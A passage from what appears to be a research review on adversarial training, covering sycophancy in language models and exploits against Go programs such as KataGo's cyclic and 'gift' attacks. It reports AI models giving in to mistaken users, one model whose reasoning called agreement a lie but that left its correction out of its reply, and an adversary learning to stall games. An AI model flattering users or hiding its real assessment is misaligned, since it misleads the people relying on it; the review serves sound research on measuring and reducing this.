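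Another option is to reward the attacker for variety, though this can make training unstable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity term to the attacker's training helped in some settings. But when the term was added to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding the attacker for approaches that differ from its earlier ones, or giving the defender varied attacks from outside sources. The outside attacks would help even if the attacker stayed narrow.

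## Persuasion partners that are sometimes right

The attackers in Self-RedTeam, AdvGRPO and AdvGame sent some harmless requests but never corrected the defender. A partner that argues about facts can correct the trainee. Trivia questions suit this practice because they come with answer keys, so a program can check which challenges the trainee should have accepted.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues based their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, on this idea. It produced the model from the opening section that hardly ever changed its answer when asked "Are you sure?" but still accepted 69% of good corrections.

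### Sycophancy

The method is meant to correct sycophancy, a language model's tendency to side with its user at the expense of accuracy. In a factual dispute, a sycophantic model capitulates. One cause is probably training on human ratings. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, cite evidence that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user, and so do models trained to predict those ratings.

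Current models still give way, especially when the user persists. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had one language model play a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns and adapts to each reply. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, four commercial models endorsed the assumption in 25–51% of conversations within five turns and in 65–97% within 25. GPT-5.6 Terra resisted best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. These figures include the 2–8% of questions on which a model missed the false assumption from the start. The simulated user was always wrong, so these rates measure only resistance.

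### Scoring a debate by where it leads

In Persuasion-Balanced Training, two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, debate each question. They first answer it separately, because a model that sees its partner's answer tends to adopt it. Then they alternate between persuading and listening. A persuader writes three replies, which rely on logic, emotion and its own credentials. A listener writes two, one after being told never to change its answer and one after being told to defer to an expert partner. Every reply starts a new branch, so the debate forms a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

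The program gives a point for each right answer and adds up the points below each reply:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in C(y)} s(y')$$

Here $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $C(y)$ is the set of replies that directly follow $y$. A reply that gives no answer, such as "I disagree", can still score well if it leads to right answers later.

Suppose the right answer is Shirley Bassey, and model A has to respond to model B on the third turn. B then writes three replies unless the two models have agreed. The points below are invented.

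| A's first answer | B's first answer | A's response | A's point | Points from B's replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassey | McCartney | Stays with Bassey | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bassey | McCartney | Switches to McCartney | 0 | – | 0 |
| McCartney | Bassey | Switches to Bassey | 1 | – | 1 |
| McCartney | Bassey | Stays with McCartney | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The program compares alternative responses to the same message. In the first two rows, it correctly prefers standing firm, by 2 to 0. In the last two, the formula, taken literally, wrongly prefers stubbornness. Conceding ends the branch after one point, while stubbornness gives B three more chances to state the right answer. Dividing each score by the number of replies it covers, including A's own response, would fix this example, because conceding would then score 1 and stubbornness 0.75. Responses on the last turn don't have this problem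 because nothing follows them. The results also suggest that comparisons favoring the wrong response did not dominate the training.

The program keeps only pairs of responses that give different answers. Most of these pairs teach resistance, so it discards enough of them to make resisting and accepting equally common, leaving 3,554 training pairs. The trainee first imitates the preferred responses, then learns from the comparisons through preference optimization, with the same kind of loss as AdvGame. Debates between the two small models were good enough to train the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

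### Balanced training against its one-sided versions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained some models only on the accepting pairs and others only on the resisting pairs. The table shows averages over three runs for Llama-3.1-70B. In the misinformation test, an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds. The last two columns come from new trivia debates, half of which called for resisting and half for accepting.

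| Training | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before and after "Are you sure?" | Right answers kept | Good corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2%, 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9%, 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2%, 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The balanced model kept more of its right answers than the untrained one and also accepted more corrections. Its $d'$ rose from 0.41 to 1.34, with only a small shift in bias towards rejecting challenges. This is an unusually good result, because most of the methods in the two previous sections increased resistance partly by making the model more likely to reject any challenge.

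Resist-only training gave the best score on misinformation, but the model then accepted only about one good correction in seven. Its accuracy barely changed after it was asked "Are you sure?", but was only 44% beforehand. In some runs the model had stopped answering questions at all, so it had no answer to change. Accuracy varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

The effect of one-sided practice is clearer in Mistral-7B. After resist-only training, the model kept 64.7% of its right answers, up from 25.3%, but accepted only 22.4% of corrections, down from 65.6%. This is roughly what a change in response bias would produce. After balanced training, it kept 53.0% of its right answers and accepted 59.2% of corrections.

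Balanced training also made debates between unequal models more reliable. When an untrained 70B model debated an 8B one, their accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model answered first, because the weaker model could talk the stronger one out of right answers. Training the 70B model reduced the gap to about 2 points and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. On yes-or-no commonsense questions, which the training did not include, the gap fell from 5.3 points to 0.8.

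### Judging the answer more than the argument

The balanced model seems to have learned a simple rule. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether the balanced Llama-3.1-8B would switch to its partner's answer, using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to its partner's. Adding the partner's apparent confidence and whether the partner was right hardly improved the prediction.

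The model treats a challenge largely as a suggestion to check against what it already knows. This works well for trivia, because a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. It would work badly for questions about a recent event or a private document, where the partner's evidence may be the only reason to change the answer.

The rule should also fail when a falsehood sounds plausible. Balanced training made the smaller models easier to mislead on TruthfulQA, a part of the misinformation test that consists largely of questions about common misconceptions. The rate of adopting the false answer rose from 31.1% to 55.2% for Mistral-7B and from 32.8% to 44.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 38.5% to 27.5% for the 70B model. Three runs of each model are too few to be confident about the size of these changes, but the pattern fits the explanation, since larger models can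 presumably identify more of the misconceptions as false.

### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Ma and colleagues, whose one-sided training appears in the opening section, provide a harder test of balanced practice. Their yielding rate is the share of right answers that a model drops when the user names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. Their updating rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when given a reference note supporting the right one. They also presented the same note as the user's own opinion. The first three columns of figures are averages over four datasets before training. The last column counts the datasets on which the two behaviours did not improve together after the model had trained on both.

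| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion | Datasets with a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% | 2 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 3 of 4 |

All four models gave less weight to a note when the user appeared to have written it. The two Llama models were therefore too quick to follow a user who offered no evidence and slightly too slow to follow one who offered some.

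Training the Llama and Gemma models only to resist pressure reduced yielding, but it also reduced updating on three of the four datasets for each model. Some of these losses were small. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, yielding fell by 26.6 points, while updating rose by 0.1 points with the reference note and fell by 3.0 with the user's version. Ma and colleagues count this as a trade-off, as they do the much larger losses elsewhere.

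Training on both behaviours worked better than the count of trade-offs suggests, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. On three datasets, yielding fell by 21 to 47 points and updating on the reference note rose by 1 to 14. On the fourth, a set of algebra problems, both rates rose. Qwen3-8B did worst, yielding more often on three datasets. On two of those, it had yielded only 6% and 4% of the time before training, so its rate had little room to fall.

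The design may also make good and bad challenges too easy to distinguish. The pressure is always a bare assertion of a wrong answer, and the reference note always supports the right one. A model could get a perfect score by trusting anything that looks like a note, but it would then accept a misleading document. In the trivia debates, good and bad challenges both came as arguments from the same kind of partner, so the trainee had to consider the answers themselves. That may be one reason balanced practice worked more consistently there.

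### Models that defer less to users and to experts

Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in current commercial models. They added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied its source. The model had answered half of the questions correctly, and for these the claim supported a wrong answer. It had answered the other half incorrectly, and for these the claim supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

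The combined rates don't show which model is better at telling good suggestions from bad, so they aren't enough to conclude that Opus 5 is stubborn and Sonnet 5 is open to correction. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so to reach 98% overall, Sonnet 5 must have followed credible sources on at least 96% of the questions where those sources were mistaken. Opus 5's 27% could mean that it accepted 54% of the good suggestions and none of the bad ones, or 54% of the bad ones and none of the good.

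Shapira and colleagues would judge a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by truth, because a model doesn't know the correct answer. By that standard, following an expert can be reasonable even when the expert is wrong. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instead judge the change by whether the answer is correct. A trainer scored that way will sometimes penalize a trainee for accepting good evidence that happened to be misleading.

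Even by the evidence-based standard, a knowledgeable model should change its mind less often. Suppose only two answers are possible. If a model gives its own answer a probability of $q$, and a source that is right a share $a$ of the time prefers the other answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{source's answer})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a model that was 99% sure of its answer, the model should still favour its own answer by 11 to 1. A model that was 75% sure should switch, since the odds are now 3 to 1 against its answer. Opus 5 may follow sources less often simply because it is surer of its answers, whether or not that confidence is justified.

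Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem. When Shapira and colleagues gave models instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, the models also became less willing to follow credible sources. Steering the internal activations of two small open models had the same result. The drops in deference to users and to other sources were correlated at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones. Simple treatments for sycophancy therefore seem to shift a general response bias, as the games about fake news did in people.

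### Mistaken belief or an attempt to please

The link would make sense if models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. Several of Shapira and colleagues' results support this. Models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. Telling models that only a private grader would see their reply made little difference, even though agreeing could not please the user in that case. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user still had some special influence.

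Tang and colleagues have evidence that points the other way. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning still contained the right position in 50–89% of the turns where these models gave in. One DeepSeek model described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. A model that had changed its answer because of the user's claim should not reason like that.

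Both accounts may be right about different situations. Shapira and colleagues mostly used a single claim, whereas Tang and colleagues' simulated user kept arguing, and emotional appeals weakened a model's position more than other tactics. If so, practice on single challenges may teach a model to weigh claims better without preparing it for a user who keeps arguing. Similarly, practice on single requests did little to help Self-RedTeam's defenders in longer attacks.

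### How far the two behaviours share internal parts

If yielding and updating use the same parts of a model, training one will tend to change the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this by removing weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much removing each weight would reduce sycophantic replies and how much it would disturb ordinary ones. Of the billions of weights, they set to zero the 1,000 that seemed to matter most for sycophancy and least for ordinary replies.

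Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and under new forms of pressure, and the models' general abilities changed little. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. Removing random weights of similar size had no comparable effect.

When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using claims from credible sources instead of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Even two selections for sycophancy, made with different examples, shared only 70–85% of their weights. Allowing for this variation, somewhat under half of the weights that the method can reliably find seem to serve both behaviours. That overlap is enough to explain a trade-off, but most of these weights might serve only one behaviour.

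The experiment also did not set up the method to preserve useful updating. The examples of behaviour to preserve included ordinary questions and instructions, but no corrections from credible sources. A designer could add such corrections and see whether sycophancy still falls. If it does, the trade-off would be partly a result of how the researchers chose the weights.

Ma and colleagues' evidence has a different weakness, which is its baseline. Besides the shared neurons described in the opening section, they found that yielding and updating shared 26 to 35 of their 50 most important attention heads, the components that move information between words. Yielding and updating also changed the model's activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. But Ma and colleagues measured both changes against a model that had received no second message. Any follow-up message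 probably alters a model's activity in some common way, and that alone would create some overlap. Comparing each kind of challenge with a neutral follow-up would remove this effect.

They also tried to separate the behaviours by removing the part that each direction shared with the other. Before this step, 5 of 36 ways of steering the models improved updating without increasing yielding, and afterwards 10 did. The gains were modest, and the test covered only TruthfulQA.

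Training may still be able to separate the two, since the balanced 70B model improved at both, at least on trivia. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work or excessive approval of their behaviour, so practice in factual disputes may not reduce either.

### Partners who are always right

The base-rate argument predicts that a trainee whose partner is always right will learn to agree with everything. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to test this using the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. In the training examples, the user always proposes the correct answer, such as 7 for 56 and 21, and the model confirms it and works through the solution. No example therefore contains sycophancy.

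The small model Gemma 2B nevertheless learned to confirm wrong answers. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same kind of data to make larger open models sycophantic. In a typical test question, the user suggests 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, when the answer is 6. Gemma could have learned to check the user's answer, since every training example showed how to find the right one, but agreeing without checking would have fitted the examples just as well.

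The straightforward remedy is to include users who are wrong. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried another in *Inoculation Prompting*. They left the answers in the training data unchanged but added a statement to each question that the user's solution was correct, then removed the statement for the test. The model is meant to learn to agree when told that the user is right, rather than as a general habit. Despite its name, the method has little to do with McGuire's weakened arguments.

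Most of these statements reduced sycophancy on divisor problems and other tasks, but they usually lowered accuracy slightly on the divisor problems. Wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user mostly failed, and some made sycophancy worse. Designers who can obtain examples of mistaken users therefore have good reason to use those instead of these statements.

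*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference pairs on neutral topics, with no disagreement in them, can make a model more sycophantic, depending on which other model wrote the pairs. Balancing correct and incorrect challenges may therefore not be enough if the model that writes the replies tends to give in.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

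Consistency training needs neither a debating partner nor an answer key. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions. In the first, a program asks the model a plain question and records the reply. It then adds a user's preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to give the recorded reply to the altered question. The second version works on the model's activations while it reads, before it writes anything. It minimizes

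$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(\text{altered question}) - h_0(\text{plain question}) \rVert^2$$

where $h_0$ stands for the activations of the original model and $h_\theta$ for those of the model in training. The program compares only the words that both questions have in common at the end.

The table shows how often two models avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and their accuracy on the same test without suggestions.

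| Model | Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy without suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| | Matching replies | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| | Matching activations | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| | Matching replies | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| | Matching activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |

The gains for Gemma are useful and cost nothing in accuracy. Gemini, which was already fairly resistant, gained less.

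The method assumes, like Mądry and colleagues' training on images, that nothing the other side adds can change the right answer. This is reasonable for a remark such as "I like answer A", which carries almost no evidence, but it would be wrong when a user points out an error. Irpan and colleagues trained and tested only with wrong suggestions, so their results do not show whether the models became worse at accepting right ones. They acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much.

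Consistency training can also strengthen a bad habit that a model already has. When Africa and Mani applied seven kinds of consistency training to models that had learned from users who were always right, only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. Training that matched replies raised sycophancy by 10.0 points on average, and training that matched activations raised it by 18.8.

These results conflict less with Irpan and colleagues' than they seem to. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose replies to plain questions were mostly sound. A model trained only to agree may write confirming, flattering replies even when the user has proposed nothing, and consistency training then copies that style. Most of the increase also occurred in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. For the Llama models, the average change was 19.8 points in those versions and close to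 zero in the assistant versions. A designer should therefore correct the habit of agreeing before training the model to be more consistent.

### Practice in reasoning: SMART

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called SMART in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They reasoned that models give way because they accept a challenge without thinking about it. SMART therefore searches through many lines of reasoning about a challenge, exploring more where the model is uncertain. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding both correct final answers and the steps that led to them.

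The reward for step $t$ is the drop in the model's uncertainty about the answer:

$$r_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the possible answers after that step. If a model starts with four equally likely answers, the entropy is 2 bits. A step that raises one of them to 70% and leaves the others at 10% each reduces it to 1.36 bits and earns 0.64. In this form, the reward is the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong, so training depends on the reward for the final answer to discourage confident mistakes.

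SMART restored most of the accuracy that the models lost under pressure. Qwen2.5-7B was right 57.8% of the time without a challenge. After "I don't think that is correct. Are you sure?" its accuracy fell to 13.2%, and SMART raised it to 59.6%. Under the same challenge, SMART raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 18.3% to 50.2%, close to the 51.9% it scored without a challenge.

Beigi and colleagues then checked whether the models had become too resistant to correction. They took 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong, had a user tentatively suggest the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted it.

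| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Imitating replies that reject wrong claims | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

Telling models to think step by step worked well on this test because it left them inclined to accept almost anything. When challenged with "Are you sure?", models given that instruction were right only 8–15% of the time. SMART was the only method in the table that did well on both tests.

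SMART's results are some evidence against the base-rate argument. The challenges in its training were all wrong, yet the trained models still accepted most good corrections. Models that imitated rejections of wrong claims, or learned only from final answers, accepted far fewer. Rewarding reasoning steps may have taught SMART's models to check the claim, which helps whether the claim is right or wrong. The evidence would be stronger if Beigi and colleagues had also reported how many corrections the models accepted before training, since even SMART may have reduced that number.

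The good corrections named an alternative answer, while the bad challenges asked only "Are you sure?", so the model could have told them apart by form. That difference can't fully explain SMART's success, because SMART also helped in another test, where the user's question itself contained an error. There it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 11.5% to 50.3%, compared with 56.7% without the error. A stricter test would word right and wrong suggestions identically, so that the model could tell them apart only by working out the answer.

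## Go programs trained against a known exploit

Many of the language models in the last few sections resisted their practice opponents well but did much less well against unfamiliar attacks. The reason is hard to isolate, because a language model also has to stay helpful and a fallible judge scores it. The board game Go avoids both problems, since it has no harmless requests to refuse and its rules settle who won. Even so, Go programs far stronger than any human have kept losing to new versions of a simple trick they had practised against.

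### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches possible continuations before choosing a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. Because it began by playing at random, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo, and then stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

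The first adversary tricked a version of KataGo that played without search into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained the adversary again, and it learned the cyclic attack instead.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo reacts too late to save the ring, and it loses the game because it loses so many stones. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

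The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, although KataGo is stronger than the best humans at both settings. Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily. The same attack worked on other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Game theorists call a player's worst-case weakness its exploitability. Let $u(\pi',\pi)$ be the chance that player $\pi'$ beats player $\pi$ when they take turns at playing first. If both played perfectly, it would be 0.5. The exploitability of $\pi$ is how far the best possible opponent exceeds that:

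$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\pi) - 0.5$$

Nobody can compute the best opponent in Go, but any adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability. A 97% win rate against KataGo means its exploitability is at least 0.47. An adversary that loses every game provides almost no information about exploitability, because a better adversary may exist. A good record against old opponents therefore cannot establish that a defender is robust.

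### Reasons to expect success in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences and explains why Go should suit them. KataGo already plays far better than people do. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas a chatbot's attacker can write anything. One player's gain is the other's loss, so playing well and being hard to exploit should not conflict in principle. The cyclic attack is also simple enough that people can easily explain to novices how to stop it.

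Self-play already resembles adversarial training, since the program constantly faces an opponent trying to beat it. Idealized versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

Tseng and colleagues set two main standards. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid, and no adversary should be able to beat it reliably after only a little training.

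### Practice on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022. He wrote out board positions based on the cyclic attack and had the program start some of its self-play games from them. Those games made up 0.08% of self-play at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the compute used for the defence. The adversary still built rings, with only slight changes to the strategy.

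The table covers two years of the contest. The last column gives the same adversary's win rate against a later KataGo network that had trained on positions from that adversary's attack.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | After more practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 0% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained once | 4,096 | 47% | – |
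| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | – |

Each repair worked against the attack it was meant for, but each time a retrained adversary found another way to win. The last adversary in the table needed only 293 GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 graphics processor) of training beyond the May 2023 one. It still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 visits.

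In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. A group that seemed dead then survives, and KataGo's position collapses. Similar shapes are harmless in most games, where the rule rarely matters, so the network may have learned to ignore the rule. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo with its search limited to one visit per move. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, doing this against KataGo with more search requires a precision that people find hard to learn.

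Practice conditions matter a lot for attackers too, as training the gift adversary showed. When Tseng and colleagues raised KataGo's search from four visits to eight in one step, the adversary won far less often and made little progress, so they added steps in between. Later it began dragging games out to the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. They worried that it might learn to stall in positions that looked winning but weren't. Counting games that reached the limit as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty eliminated them.

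One objection to this test is that KataGo had very little training against the exploit. The 8% figure compares the adversary's extra training with all of KataGo's training over the same period, and well over 99% of KataGo's games did not involve the hand-made positions. A program that practised far more against real adversaries might have learned a more general defence.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

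The second defence tests that possibility. Starting from the June 2022 network, Tseng and colleagues trained a defender against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved defender, and repeated this nine times. In its training rounds, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. Because the defender makes every move in a self-play game, those games each yield twice as many moves to learn from, so about 10% of its new training data came from games against the adversary.

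In each round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100% even against such a weak player. The final defender also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its store of training games was large enough to keep games from every previous round. Testing it only on those opponents would have made the defence look successful.

Tseng and colleagues instead tested the final defender against the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, and two others from outside the nine rounds. The "atari" adversary started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings, and the "stall" adversary started from the finished version. The table lists each adversary's win rate against the defender and its training compute as a share of the defender's.

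| Opponent | Share of compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall adversary | 9% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo before the nine rounds | 77% | – | 66% | – |

The atari adversary learned to build a ring without having seen any of the nine rounds. *Iterated adversarial training* describes how the adversary first induces the defender to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. These shapes are usually strong and efficient, but here they become links in a ring. After about 500 GPU-days, the adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits. The original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the undefended program.

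The last row of the table shows that the final defender lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, although resisting attacks and playing well should be compatible in Go. This is a modest loss of strength, equivalent to about 115 points on the Elo scale, a standard rating system for games. Doubling the computing speed adds 150 to 250 points, according to an estimate on KataGo's own site. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in advance.

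The 5% figure understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defender's adversarial training, because it also counts 21,681 GPU-days of ordinary training before the first round. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are 21% of that. Training the adversaries in those rounds took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so only a few hundred of the 6,600 GPU-days went into training the defender itself.

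Nine rounds may have been too few, but the training curves give some reason to doubt that more of the same would be enough. Each defender's progress against its current adversary levelled off quickly, and the defenders then lacked new attacks to learn from.

The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the defender searched 16 visits or more. But the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all the defenders, including the ones those three had struggled against. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck, so their failures were weak evidence that the defence had started to work.

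### A different kind of network

Most of the leading Go programs that lost to the cyclic attack use convolutional neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring points first and from larger areas in later layers. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on a large ring. Transformers, which can relate distant points directly, might avoid the problem.

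Earlier evidence was inconclusive. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that convolutional networks that processed wider areas in each step did no better, but those networks were trained on KataGo's old games, which may have passed on the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which processes the board like an image, entirely on games it played against itself. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it played at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which loses to amateurs and was not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

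This makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause, but it is weaker evidence that transformers in general can't be robust. The network had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and retraining the adversary took about 400, so the attack needed a lot of compute by comparison. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite a network that mixes the two designs, which was more robust than a similar convolutional one but still vulnerable.

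### What the defenders failed to learn

The rings in these attacks differ in size, position, and the shape of the small group inside. These differences look subtle to people and don't make the attacks harder for them to stop. An amateur can defend almost every time by capturing the inner group or, against the atari adversary, by not filling the last empty point next to their own stones.

The defenders learned to handle each kind of ring they met, but this did not help them much with the next kind. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play provides few of them. They can also be arranged in an enormous number of ways, because the outcome depends on how many empty points surround each group and which side can capture first. An adversary, like AdvGRPO's repetitive attackers, settles on one arrangement that works, so the defender sees much the same ring in thousands of games.

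A novice has a large advantage over KataGo because someone can explain the idea to them. One sentence about capturing the inner group applies to every ring. KataGo learns only from positions, moves and results, so its designers have to convey the idea through examples, and they don't know which ones would teach the network the general rule.

### How much more search helps

More search did protect the defenders from some attacks. The atari adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and further training did not raise it much. By comparison, the undefended KataGo lost 97% of games to the original adversary at 4,096 visits. The nine rounds therefore helped against new attackers, provided that the program could search enough.

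Search helps most against attacks that take few moves. The gift attack is this short, so a program that searches a little further ahead can detect the loss in advance. A ring may take dozens of moves to close, and the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, searching ahead corrects the mistake only when the search reaches the capture itself.

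Raising the defended program's search sixteenfold, from 4,096 visits to 65,536, reduced the ninth adversary's win rate only from 59% to 42%. Tseng and colleagues found that as search increased, all the defended programs improved more slowly against their strongest adversaries than a program does against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### One practice partner or a league

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since convolution is an unlikely cause. A program that plays only itself always meets an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. If neither side sees that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, and the mistake goes unpunished. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination, however, and acknowledge that the weakness could instead come from deep learning more generally.

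Rock-paper-scissors shows how practice against only the latest opponent can go wrong. A player facing rock learns paper, the next opponent learns scissors, and the player goes back to rock. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but nobody becomes harder to beat. A player who must do well against all the past strategies together tends towards mixing the three moves equally, which no opponent can exploit.

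DeepMind applied this idea in training AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main players trained in a league against copies of themselves and frozen earlier players, and they more often faced opponents that tended to beat them. The league also included exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses rather than to become good all-round players. DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to an early starting point so that they would search for new weaknesses.

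The nine-round defence partly resembled such a league, since the defender kept learning from its games with earlier adversaries. But each adversary was trained from the previous one, and all of them built rings. Resetting attackers would probably add some variety, though not reliably. The gift and atari adversaries both started from the same early version of the original attacker, but only the gift adversary found a new exploit, while the atari adversary built another ring.

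Tseng and colleagues consider training against a population promising but did not test it in Go. AlphaStar's rank does not show whether such training works, because the rank comes from games against humans who were trying to play well, and KataGo would also have done well against them. Compute is another obstacle when finding attacks takes 18 times as much of it as learning to stop them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an approach called MADRID that needs less compute. It searches for a varied set of situations in which a program plays badly, without training an adversary.

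### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a good deal since. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to correct blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025. The project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving self-play to transformers in late August. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer.

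The vision transformer's failure gives some reason to expect that the new networks are still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. But they have had far more training, including the practice on blind spots, and nobody appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained adversary. KataGo's ratings can't replace such a test, because they come from games between KataGo networks. The project uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but closely related networks may share a weakness.

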